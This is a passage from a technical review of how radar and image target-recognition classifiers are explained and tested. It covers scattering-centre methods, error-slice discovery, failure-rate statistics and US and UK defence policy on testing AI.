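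The echo's strength stays constant over the 2.9 degrees. For a dihedral one metre long, it would fall to zero 0.9 degrees from the direction the dihedral faces, because of the sinc factor. The dihedral would also appear in the image as a line about a metre long. Length is therefore fairly easy to estimate for large reflectors, but frequency dependence is much harder. Over the sweep, the trihedral's echo grows by about 5%, a top hat's by 2.5% and a sphere's not at all, so a little noise can cause one type to be mistaken for another.

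### Finding the scatterers in an image

A common way to estimate the parameters is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which *Hierarchical Fusion of Convolutional Neural Networks and Attributed Scattering Centers* describes. The algorithm starts with a library of predicted echoes for many combinations of parameters. It finds the echo that best matches the measured signal, adds it to a list, re-estimates the amplitudes of all the echoes on the list, and subtracts their sum from the measured signal. It then repeats the search on the remainder until only the estimated level of noise is left.

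*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) notes that methods of this kind usually depend on thresholds tuned by trial and error, which limits their use on new data. According to *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding*, the usual methods are also very sensitive to speckle and miss weak scatterers. Their output is an unordered list, which may contain ten trihedrals without indicating which one belongs to the turret.

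One way to connect scatterers to vehicle parts is to derive the scatterers from a 3D model of the vehicle instead of estimating them from an image. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (2026) calls this the forward approach. AlphaGalileo's *Mapping radar scattering onto 3D targets* describes a simulator that adjusts how strongly each point on a 3D model reflects, and so shows which places on the target produce the strong echoes from a given angle. Its developers tried it on a simple reflector scene and a model of a T-72. The simulator explains the image, but finding out which of those echoes a classifier uses requires a separate test.

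### Describing what a network relied on

The scattering model makes such a test possible on a trained network. The engineer computes the echo of one fitted scatterer, subtracts it from the signal, rebuilds the chip and runs the network again. She can also move or weaken the scatterer. For the hedge that a network mistook for a vehicle, these two changes would separate the effect of the bright points' spacing from that of their brightness. If the fit is good, the speckle around the points stays in place, so the altered chip differs less from the network's training images than a chip with a black square does.

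Another option is to test for concepts that experts already use. In *Concept-Based Explanations for Millimeter Wave Radar Target Recognition*, Shang, Zheng and colleagues apply TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept. They draw the concepts from experts' experience reading radar spectra and describe the work as exploratory. Their data are not SAR images, but a "trihedral" or a "row of top hats" could serve as a concept for SAR in the same way.

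Wang and colleagues go further and re-express a network's features as scatterers before the network assigns a label. The input is a chip and the scatterers OMP fitted to it. The program sorts the scatterers into groups, usually six, either by the types in the table or by the overall similarity of their parameters. It then rebuilds an image from each group, so one image might contain only the dihedrals.

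A network converts the chip and the group images into features. A further module learns to split the chip's features into approximations of the groups' features, and a matrix factorisation refines the split. If W₁ is a compressed version of the chip's features and P₁ is the first group's share, the program computes W₂ = W₁ − P₁, then W₃ = W₂ − P₂, and so on. Finally, a single layer of weights produces the class scores. The intended result is a sum that a person can read:

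score for a class = Σ (weight of group i × features of group i)

Because the label comes from the separated features, these weights are part of the decision itself, unlike the weights of a LIME surrogate. However, besides the matrices for the six groups, the classifier receives a seventh, W₇, which is whatever remains after the six subtractions. If the network has learned the texture of the grass, that information could survive in W₇, but Wang and colleagues plot weights only for the six groups. They also rescale these weights to run from 1 to 10, which hides whether a group counts for or against a class.

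On the standard MSTAR test, the method labelled 99.96% of chips correctly with 220 training chips per class, 96.4% with 20 and 80.7% with 5. It scored 90.7% on six types of aircraft and 85.1% on six types of ship, where the best rival in the comparison scored 56.7%. However, it correctly labelled only 31% of the fishing vessels and none of the general cargo ships. Wang and colleagues do not use the group weights to find out why, although an explanation should help with exactly this kind of failure. Some of the ship results also need rechecking, because the figure for container ships is exactly 84.59% at four training-set sizes.

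The experiments varied the amount of training data, the number of groups and the type of network, but not the conditions that cause most trouble in the field, so they give no evidence that describing features as scatterers makes a network more reliable at a steep angle or in a new scene.

### Building scatterers and parts into the network

Other designs use scattering from the first layers onwards. In *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025), a component called a scattering perceptron extracts local scattering information from the image. The network then groups this information into five or six parts, depending on the dataset, without part labels, and combines them to choose a class. It can also output the share that each part contributed to each class.

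On a collection of aircraft images, the same part contributed most for every type of aircraft. The paper interprets this part as general information about aircraft, which seems reasonable, but it does little to explain why the network chose one type over another. Since the software finds the parts by itself, a person has to look at pictures to decide whether part 4 is an engine or a wing. The paper claims only a rough separation of the parts.

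PAN, a 2023 network, uses the scattering centre model to divide a target into parts and learns how much attention to give each one. It reached 99.84% accuracy with the MSTAR vehicles divided into five parts, so the physical structure did not noticeably reduce accuracy, at least on this easy test.

Many networks take the scatterers as a second input. *Bidirectional Interaction Fusion Network based on EC-Maps and SAR Images*, for example, converts them back into an image, lets the two images' features influence each other and combines the resulting decisions. Wang and colleagues object that only the input of such networks is interpretable, because the features that determine the label are as opaque as before. The objection is sound, since a network that receives a list of trihedrals may not use them.

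Wen, Ma and Ding (2020), in *SAR Target Physics Interpretable Recognition Method*, offer a more transparent alternative. Their program uses a 3D model of each vehicle's scatterers to calculate where each scatterer should appear for the radar's settings, then compares the prediction with the image. It adjusts the assumed viewing angle to improve the match and labels the target according to the final match score. An analyst can see which predicted scatterer the program matched to which echo. Wen and colleagues report that the method works under a range of changed conditions, but they tested it only in simulation, and it needs a detailed model of every vehicle.

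### How many patches a network combines

A sum of separate groups is easy to read, but networks also respond to combinations. Feng, Ji and colleagues, in *Analytical Interpretation of the Gap of CNN’s Cognition*, measured these by hiding patches of an image. For two patches i and j, and a set S of other visible patches, they define the interaction as

f(i, j, S) − f(i, S) − f(j, S) + f(S)

where f is the network's score when only the listed patches are visible. The result is positive if the two patches add more together than separately. The surplus of 2 for target and clutter in the invented T-72 scores is an interaction of this kind, and it is still 12 − 7 − 4 + 1 = 2 when the shadow is visible too. The number of other visible patches is the order of the interaction. A low-order interaction needs only a few patches, while a high-order one needs most of the image.

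Feng and colleagues divided each image into 81 patches and tested four common convolutional networks on MSTAR and on ten classes of photographs. They used five images per class and averaged the interactions of neighbouring patches over 50 random sets S for each order. The networks' interactions were strongest on photographs when very few or nearly all of the other patches were visible, and on SAR images when an intermediate number were visible. This finding appears in the paper's abstract and results section but is reversed in its conclusion.

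They suggest that a few patches of background can identify the object in a photograph, as waves suggest a whale, but not the target in a SAR image, where the background is plain. This is doubtful for MSTAR, where Shaya's network labelled 73% of the chips from a frame of ground alone. The middle orders could instead arise because the network combines small amounts of evidence from both the vehicle and the ground.

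Feng and colleagues' conclusion that networks process SAR images much as people do has even weaker support. Twenty volunteers rated how confident they were that a masked image contained a specific object, and for SAR images their confidence rose fastest at intermediate amounts of masking. The study measured changes in confidence for the volunteers but interactions between pairs of patches for the networks. Similar curves would not mean that both relied on the same patches.

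The study gives a reason to distrust explanations based on a single scatterer. If a network needs a moderate number of patches together, the arrangement of several scatterers probably matters more than any one of them. Each patch is about three metres across on a standard chip and can contain several scatterers, so the patches are too coarse to show which arrangement matters.

### Whether physical features make failures rarer

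In *融合电磁散射特征的SAR目标识别方法综述*, a Chinese review of recognition methods that use scattering features, Xing and Zhang claim that these features are unaffected by changes in azimuth and resolution and are robust to noise. The claim about azimuth is too strong, because under the model's formula a one-metre dihedral disappears within a degree of azimuth. The vehicle's shape stays the same, but software can use this only if it can predict which reflectors will be visible from the new direction, as Wen and colleagues' program does.

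The review also reports that scattering features used alone are complicated to design, slow to compute and less accurate than deep ones. Combining the two is meant to recover the accuracy, but it brings back features that nobody can inspect. Adding scattering centres doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on MSTAR with ten training chips per class, two earlier networks that used scattering centres scored 62.9% and 88.0%, against 92.3% for their own.

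The evidence that failures become easier to explain is mostly indirect. Wang and colleagues show that the rebuilt scatterer images are similar within a class, that their factorisation has a small error and that the group weights differ between classes. The similarity may be high largely because images rebuilt from a few scatterers are mostly black. The small error means that the components add up closely to the network's features, but it isn't evidence that the component for dihedrals responds to dihedrals. *A SAR Target Recognition Strategy* judges its network's interpretability from visualisations, which, like heatmaps, can look right without reflecting how the network works.

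None of these studies checks its explanation against a known cause, although the scattering model would make this easy. An engineer could add an artificial trihedral's echo to the ground area of every training chip in one class, then add the same echo to chips of other classes to confirm that the trained network had learned to use it. A correct explanation should then identify the trihedral as evidence for the class. If the explanation pointed to the vehicle's dihedrals instead, the engineer would know not to trust it on real errors.

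Errors in extracting the scatterers can also affect both the label and its explanation. *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) warns that fixed physical inputs strongly influence a network's performance and may not suit the task. If two reflectors on a tank cancel each other in one pixel, and OMP fits a trihedral to a bright fence post nearby, the network receives a description of a vehicle that does not exist. The explanation then repeats the mistake in precise physical terms, which an analyst may find more convincing than a blurred heatmap. OMP provides a partial warning by computing how much of the signal the fitted scatterers fail to reproduce. A large remainder is a reason to distrust the explanation, but the remainder can be small even when some of the scatterers do not belong to the vehicle.

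## Finding the conditions under which a model fails

Heatmaps and fitted scatterers explain one output at a time. Someone deciding where to use a system also needs to know whether its errors occur under particular conditions, such as snow or low-resolution video. A planner can check the forecast for snow before a mission but has no way to know in advance that an image will contain a misleading row of bright points.

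Overall accuracy can hide a condition under which a model fails. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 50 of the images show snow. If 25 of the 100 errors are in the snow images, accuracy is 50% in snow and about 92% elsewhere. The snow images form an error slice, a group of inputs that share a describable condition and on which the model performs unusually badly. If the test records include the weather, a table of accuracy by weather shows the slice. Error slice discovery is the search for slices whose conditions nobody has recorded.

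### From test images to named groups

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a five-step method in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). First, they run the classifier on labelled test images and note which images it misclassifies. Second, they use a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Third, they subtract the average embedding of each class from the embeddings of the images in that class. Fourth, they compress each result to ten numbers and run a clustering algorithm, which finds dense groups and leaves out scattered images. Fifth, they give GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster, and it lists up to five things the images have in common.

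The subtraction is there because the main object usually dominates an embedding. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for the vehicle and the second for snow:

| Image | Embedding | After subtracting the class average |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 in snow | (9, 2) | (0, 1) |
| T-72 on grass | (9, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Truck in snow | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Truck on grass | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the T-72 in snow is 2 units from the T-72 on grass and 8 from the truck in snow, so a clustering algorithm would group the images by vehicle. Subtracting the class averages, (9, 1) and (1, 1), makes the two snow images coincide, and the algorithm then groups the images by ground.

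This works only if each class appears in varied surroundings. If every T-72 stood in snow and every truck on grass, the averages would be (9, 2) and (1, 0), and all the images would become (0, 0). If three-quarters of the T-72s and one-quarter of the trucks were in snow, a T-72 in snow would become (0, 0.5), which is as far from a truck on grass, at (0, −0.5), as from a truck in snow, at (0, 1.5). A classifier is also most likely to learn the ground as a shortcut when ground and class are correlated, so the subtraction can erase the condition that the engineer is looking for.

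### How often slice discovery succeeds

The TNO method is a variation on an earlier one by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. Domino also embeds the images and describes the groups, but it takes the classifier's errors into account when it forms them. For each image, it computes how well a candidate slice fits as

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(true label | slice)^γ × P(predicted label | slice)^γ

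With γ at zero, the slices depend only on how the images look. A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of error, for example trucks labelled as tanks, even if they look less alike. Alblas and colleagues use the errors only at the end, when they compute the accuracy in each TNO cluster. A cluster can therefore contain similar images that the classifier gets right and wrong, which makes the error rate easy to interpret. But the clustering is not directed towards the conditions that cause errors.

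Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often slice discovery works by testing it on 1,235 problems with known answers, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some problems the slice was a rare kind of input, in others many of its labels were wrong, and in others it lacked a feature that usually accompanied the class. In a real case of the last kind, a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them, and so misses untreated patients.

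Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type. For slices caused by a misleading correlation, its clustering step did worse than sorting the images by true and predicted label. That is discouraging for radar, where models that rely on the background are using a correlation of this type. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security. Because Domino missed most of the known slices, finding none is weak evidence that a model is sound.

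### Dog photographs

Alblas and colleagues started with dogs because vision-language models are trained on many images of them. Their classifier identified 93 breeds with 90% accuracy on 887 test photographs. The method found nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture. In a manual check, the leading words of each cluster's description matched between 79% and 100% of its images.

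The worst cluster had 71% accuracy, and its description mentioned cluttered backgrounds and low resolution or blur. It contained only 14 images, and the classifier got four wrong, compared with the one or two expected at the average error rate. If every image had a 10% chance of error, a group of 14 would have four or more errors about 4% of the time. Among nine such groups, the chance that at least one would have that many errors is about one in three. The cluster is therefore weak evidence that blur is a real weakness of this classifier, though it may well be one.

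The clustering algorithm did not assign 469 of the photographs (53%) to any cluster. Judging by the reported accuracies, these photographs account for about half of the classifier's errors (about 42 of roughly 84). GPT-5 mini still described them as "side-facing, outdoor, low-angle, occluded, cluttered-background", so a fluent description does not prove that the images in a group have anything in common.

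In a second experiment, Alblas and colleagues altered every test photograph in one of five ways, choosing the type and strength at random: motion blur, artificial snow, artificial rain, a blackout spreading from one side, or vertical bars. Accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. This time the method placed every image in one of three clusters. One held the snow and rain, another the motion blur and side blackouts, and the third nearly all the images with bars. The descriptions included "noise-overlay", "vertical occlusion" and "blur", although one also included "indoor", which did not fit its images consistently.

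The experiment shows that the embeddings reflect these disturbances. It is a weaker test of whether clustering finds errors, because every image was disturbed and the published results do not give the accuracy in each cluster. The strength of the disturbance also had no effect on the grouping. An image with 20% of its area hidden could fall in the same cluster as one with 80% hidden, so an engineer could not use a cluster's average accuracy to determine how much snow the classifier can tolerate.

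### Three videos from Ukraine

The first military test used 289 images of vehicles cropped from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier was itself a vision-language model, PE-Core, used without further training. Alblas and colleagues reported these groups:

| Description by GPT-5 mini | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting | 57 | 44% |
| angle, lighting, color, background, occlusion | 34 | 82% |
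| road, forest, frontal, overcast, occluded | 50 | 84% |
| viewpoint, background, lighting, occlusion, snow | 26 | 100% |
| snow-covered background, armored vehicles, side view, low-contrast lighting, partial occlusions | 61 | 79% |
| viewpoint, snow, low-contrast, motion-blur, occlusion | 15 | 100% |
| (in no cluster) snowy-road, overhead-angle, low-contrast, large-dark-silhouettes, partial-occlusion | 46 | 89% |

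The first cluster contains a fifth of the images and half of the errors, so the method isolated a serious weakness. However, the cluster is almost identical to one of the three videos, on which the classifier scored 45%, so sorting the results by file name would have revealed the same weakness. The description also omits the poor quality of that footage, which Alblas and colleagues considered obvious.

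The descriptions are misleading without the accuracies. The three clusters whose descriptions mention snow have a combined accuracy of about 87%, compared with 78% for all the images, so snow was not a problem for this classifier. Occlusion appears in every description except that of the worst cluster. The instructions to GPT-5 mini may be partly responsible, because it was told to focus on factors that might cause misclassification. It then lists plausible difficulties even for a cluster with no errors. Showing it images from a bad cluster beside images from a good one and asking how they differ might work better.

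PE-Core was the model under test, and it also produced the embeddings used to examine it. If it can't represent the difference between two vehicles, the embeddings won't show it. Eyuboglu and colleagues found a related problem with photographs, where slices based on a classifier's own features were clearly worse than slices based on a separate network's, except when the error came from a correlation.

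Adding two larger collections of military vehicles brought the total to 2,197 images and 22 clusters. Most of the clusters came from a single collection, and their descriptions often repeated phrases such as "low resolution" and "occluded". Alblas and colleagues had tested the classifier only on the Ukrainian images, so this part of the study covers how the images group but not the classifier's errors.

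Alblas and colleagues suggest two reasons why the method did worse on vehicles. Vision-language models train on far fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs, and military images have less varied surroundings, so a class average contains some of the background as well as the vehicle. Their measurements fit this account. The dog embeddings grouped strongly by breed before the subtraction but not after it. In the Ukrainian images, the embeddings grouped only weakly by vehicle before the subtraction, which barely changed the grouping. They acknowledge that the study can't separate the two reasons. A third possibility is that the clustering settings did not suit the vehicles, because they had chosen the settings that gave the best-separated clusters on the dog photographs.

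Three videos are too few to show which conditions matter in general, and the newly recorded collection came from only two sites. Alblas and colleagues suggest subtracting the average of each video instead of each class, which should help to reveal conditions that vary within a video. But this would also remove any condition that lasts for a whole video, including the poor quality that best explains the errors here.

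None of these collections contains radar images. Vision-language models are trained mainly on colour photographs, and Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) caution in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that these models may poorly represent other kinds of image, such as thermal ones. However, a radar records its own wavelength, resolution and depression angle, so an engineer can tabulate accuracy against these conditions without any embedding.

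### Changing one condition at a time

Slice discovery can find only conditions that the test images already contain. In controlled probing, an engineer creates the condition by editing a real image or rendering a simulated scene, and keeps everything else the same. Any change in the output must then come from the condition. For example, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) varies the weather in a driving simulator while an obstacle hides a fixed fraction of a stop sign.

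In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and the BMP-1. They covered an exact share of each test photograph with grey pixels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and at each level varied only the pattern. The patterns included vertical bars, a block sliding in from the side, rain streaks and small snowflakes.

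PE-Core labelled 81% of the clear photographs correctly. When about 80% of the pixels were hidden, bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and rain lowered it by 60.2, to about 21%. The vehicles, backgrounds and number of hidden pixels were the same, so the difference must come from the pattern of hidden pixels. The term "occlusion", which recurs in the TNO descriptions, is therefore too vague to specify when this model fails.

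The experiment also shows that high accuracy on clear images is a poor guide for choosing a model to use in snow. For another vision-language model, van Woerden and colleagues trained a new final layer on a few images of each vehicle, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 84.0%. But when snow hid 30% of the pixels, the retrained version was less accurate than the original, at 43.1% compared with 49.1%.

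Grey streaks are a crude substitute for rain, which also lowers contrast, wets the vehicle and blurs distant objects. The result is about scattered grey pixels, so applying it to bad weather is an assumption. Simulators can represent more of these effects, and Fokkinga (2024) notes that they give full control over the object and the scene. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that detectors tested in simulation followed many of the trends seen in real tests, but conclusions still depend on how faithful the simulation is. A sensible check is to simulate a few conditions for which real images exist and see whether accuracy falls by a similar amount. If it does not, there is little reason to trust the simulator's results for rarer conditions.

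### Listing failures before they happen

Engineers had a systematic way of looking for failures long before neural networks. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system step by step and lists how each step could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies this to a learned model. Experts score each failure for how often it occurs (O), how severe it is (S) and how likely it is to go unnoticed (D). The risk priority number is the product

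RPN = O × S × D

On scales of 1 to 10, a computer fault that is rare, serious and obvious might score 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. Wrong labels on low-resolution video might score 7 × 7 × 9 = 441, because they are common, serious and hard to notice, since the network can be confident about them. The scores are judgements, so they help to rank problems but do not measure risk.

Whether FMEA suits a learned model depends on how specific the entries are. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines a safety standard for cars, argues that learned software has its own kinds of fault, such as a poor training set, but fails in the usual way, by giving an incorrect output for some input. It concludes that the existing analysis still applies. This is true but not very helpful, because an entry like "wrong label for some image" gives an engineer nothing specific to prevent. Engineers can often trace which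 inputs cause an error in conventional software, but Alblas and colleagues point out that testing every possible image is not feasible for a vision model.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a more detailed version. It analyses the cause of each failure, the signal that would reveal it and the control that would limit it. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the operating loop around them, the conduct of AI agents, and networks and governance. Most errors of a target classifier belong to the first level, which includes shortcut learning, poorly calibrated confidence and changes in the input data. An operator who trusts every label adds an organisational cause that testing the classifier alone would not reveal.

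For target recognition, a useful row might read "low-resolution video; fine detail lost; image sharpness below a set limit; send to an analyst". Slice discovery can produce candidates for such rows from test images, and experts can add conditions that the images lack. Probing can then replace some of the guesswork in the scores. If 5% of a mission's images come from low-resolution video and the classifier mislabels 55% of them, this condition alone causes errors on about 2.8% of all images. Pan and colleagues warn that incident reports can't supply such rates unless someone also records how much the system was used. They also advise retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

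### Confirming a cause

The worst cluster in the Ukrainian videos shows that errors are associated with one video. Poor image quality is the most likely cause, but this remains a hypothesis because that video may also show different vehicles, viewing angles or ground. Identifying the cause matters because each calls for a different remedy. A better camera would help with poor image quality but might not help with an unfamiliar viewing angle.

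An engineer could test the hypothesis on frames from the other two videos, on which the classifier scored 81% and 88%, by lowering their resolution and adding compression until they match the poor-quality video. If accuracy falls to around 45%, poor quality is enough to cause this many errors. If it stays above 80%, the cause lies elsewhere. The test compares each frame with its own degraded copy, so neither the vehicle nor the ground can account for the change. She should also pass some frames through the same software without degrading them, in case the editing itself confuses the classifier.

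Researchers can also intervene in the training data, as Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) did in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* for eight types of vehicle in infrared images. They trained a detector on real images from some directions and simulated images from others, then tested it on real images from directions missing from the real training data. For a pair of vehicles that the detector confused, they compared heatmaps for the correct and incorrect labels to find features the vehicles shared. They then altered the 3D models to weaken those features, or to strengthen features that set the vehicles apart, and retrained the detector.

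Adding the first simulated images raised the mean average precision by 4.6 percentage points, to 94.6%, and the alterations raised it to 96.1%. A fall in the targeted confusion supports the suspected cause, but altering the models also makes the training images more varied, which could help by itself. The evidence would be much stronger if an equally large change to a part that the heatmaps did not mark produced no gain.

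Some conditions cause large losses in accuracy only in combination. A classifier might lose 2 points in snow and 3 at low resolution, but 40 when a low-resolution camera films a vehicle in snow. Changing one condition at a time would miss this. Testing every combination can require many more tests. Five conditions at four levels each give 1,024 combinations, while changing one condition at a time gives 16 settings, including the normal case. Clusters of real images can help by showing which conditions tend to occur together, so that the engineer can test those combinations first.

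## Testing before fielding and the operator's use of explanations

Once engineers know which conditions to test, they have to decide how many trials each one needs. If a classifier labels 300 test images without an error, that result only puts an upper bound on its true failure rate. A classifier that fails on one image in 1,000 would pass such a test about three times in four.

If the classifier fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n images without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

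p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 images the bound is about 1%. A classifier that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. The probability that the failure rate is below 1% also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%. Engineers often approximate the bound for n images with no failures as 3/n. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

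If only 6 of the 300 images show snow, the upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 39%. A classifier that failed on 39% of snowy images would fail on only 0.8% of a test set with this mix, so the overall result can't rule it out. In a winter campaign where half the images show snow, the same classifier would fail on about 20% of all images. Lowering the bound for snow to 5% takes 59 trials in snow without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A bound of 5% on each of the 1,024 combinations of five conditions, with four levels each, would take 60,416 failure-free trials.

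The same reasoning applies to false alarms over an area. If a flight over 30 square kilometres produces no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 0.1 per square kilometre, which is still far too high for a radar with the daily coverage expected of Global Hawk.

### Fewer trials than images

These bounds assume independent trials, but test images usually come in batches. Suppose the 300 images are frames from ten flights, 30 from each. The frames from one flight share the weather, the ground and often the vehicle, so the classifier may get all 30 right or all 30 wrong. In that extreme case the test has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Real data fall somewhere in between, and readers can't tell where if the test report gives only the number of frames.

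A passing result is also weaker evidence when a team has tested many versions of a network. If the team tests 20 versions, each on 300 new images, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%, at least one version has about a 63% chance of passing without an error. The team can avoid this by choosing one version first and then testing it on images that played no part in the choice.

Running more trials cannot bound the failure rate for images unlike those in the test. In the 2021 Air Force account of the missile-finding program, the new sensor looked almost straight down, so testing thousands more oblique images would not have bounded the failure rate for that view. Validation, the check that a system is fit for its intended use, therefore depends on whether the test images resemble those in that use. A system can pass verification, the check that it meets its specification, even if the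 specification omits a condition such as snow.

### Failures that nobody has seen yet

Testers can also estimate how likely the next image is to reveal a new kind of failure. Suppose a classifier makes 12 errors on 300 images. Five come from low-resolution video, four from camouflage nets, and the other three each have a cause seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of causes seen only once divided by the number of trials. Here it is 3/300, or 1%, because each of those three images would have revealed a new kind of failure if it had come last.

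A team that looks at this estimate after every trial, and stops as soon as it is low enough, will tend to stop at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that remains valid whenever the team decides to stop. For a candidate probability u, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every trial that no new kind of failure will appear. Each trial multiplies the money by

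1 + λ(u − d)

where d is 1 if the trial reveals a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. As long as the true chance of a new failure is u or higher, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. If the money does reach 20, the testers can reject u as too high.

With u at 1% and λ at 1, each trial without a new failure multiplies the money by 1.01, so 302 such trials in a row are enough. A single new failure would lose almost all the money. The method therefore divides the money among many bet sizes and many starting points, so that the new failures common early in testing do not permanently count against a long run without them later. This requires some extra trials.

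The bound relies on two conditions that are hard to meet in target recognition. First, test inputs must be drawn independently from the conditions of use, or from conditions with a known relation to them. An opponent can change the conditions of use after the test by adopting new camouflage. Second, engineers must decide which failures are of the same kind. If they treat every wrong label as one kind, no new kind can appear after the first error, so the bound falls steadily however many separate causes remain. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents and got tighter bounds than the standard Good–Turing method gives. Its usefulness for radar or infrared images is untested.

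### Binding rules and advice

The main US rule on testing autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It is department policy, not law, and binds the department's own organisations. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Programmes must verify and validate hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and test again after software changes. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, which is a weaker requirement than explaining each label.

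How much of the directive applies to an ATR system depends on how its labels are used. If a weapon's software finds and identifies possible targets but an operator selects the one to attack, the directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. The weapon is then subject to the testing rules but not to the extra review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. Software that only marks vehicles in imagery for an analyst may not count as part of a weapon, even if its labels later contribute to a strike.

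The department's six Responsible AI tenets, set out in a memorandum of May 2021, are weaker. They cover oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. The department expects its programmes to follow them, but a programme that doesn't is not breaching an instruction. The director of a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the public radio network NPR that the tenets are a memo and "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

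The newest document is the Artificial Intelligence Strategy of January 2026, a memorandum from the Secretary. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the strategy sets new timelines for development, calls for an "AI first" force, and directs the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect missions. Under the strategy, Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Measuring mission impact can be compatible with careful testing, but it doesn't replace counting false alarms, because a system that speeds up every search could look successful while sending analysts to the wrong vehicles.

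The first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the British Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is a directive that the ministry's staff must follow. It implements five earlier ethical principles, one of which requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the systems be designed to make this possible. NATO's six principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include explainability and reliability. They are political commitments among the allies, and each country decides how to test its own systems.

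None of these documents sets a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum number of trials in snow. Each programme has to set those numbers in its own requirements, and if those requirements are weak, a duty to test rigorously is weak too.

### How much checking takes place

GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects in the department, at least one of them for automatic target recognition. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment, although monitoring is the only way to notice a shift that the test did not include.

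The survey shows that gaps exist in real projects, but ten projects are too few to estimate how common such gaps are across the department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when a monitoring plan might reasonably not exist yet. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The survey does not show whether the gaps caused any wrong label.

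The evidence about staffing is firmer because it comes from counts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the division for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The council through which parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four of those parts described problems in that period that more collaboration could have helped with.

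Independent testing of weapons has also lost staff. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials before fielding, to drop functions that the law did not require and to cut civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The legal duty to test did not change, but fewer people were available to check whether tests adequately covered conditions such as snow.

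GAO also asked the department to require test plans in which trials continue through development, so that testing keeps up with changing software. These trials would be supported by digital twins, which are computer models kept in step with the real system. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in March 2026. This approach would help with retesting a learned classifier after each update, provided someone has first checked the digital images against real ones.

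### From DARPA's programme to the present tools

DARPA, the agency behind the MSTAR collection, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence from 2017 to 2021. Its research teams built models meant to make decisions that people could follow, some for analysing data such as images and video and others for autonomous systems, and they had to test their explanations on users. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reports that users preferred decisions with explanations to those without. Such a preference is easy to obtain in a survey and is little guide to how many wrong labels a person catches. The retrospective also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting them could hurt performance.

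The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability offers public software libraries for testing image classifiers and detectors. One of them, XAITK-Saliency, comes from a toolkit that began under the DARPA programme, which has since ended. It produces heatmaps, mainly by masking. A heatmap can be faithful to the network and still be useless to the person reading it, and the library does not measure how often operators accept wrong labels or how long they take to decide.

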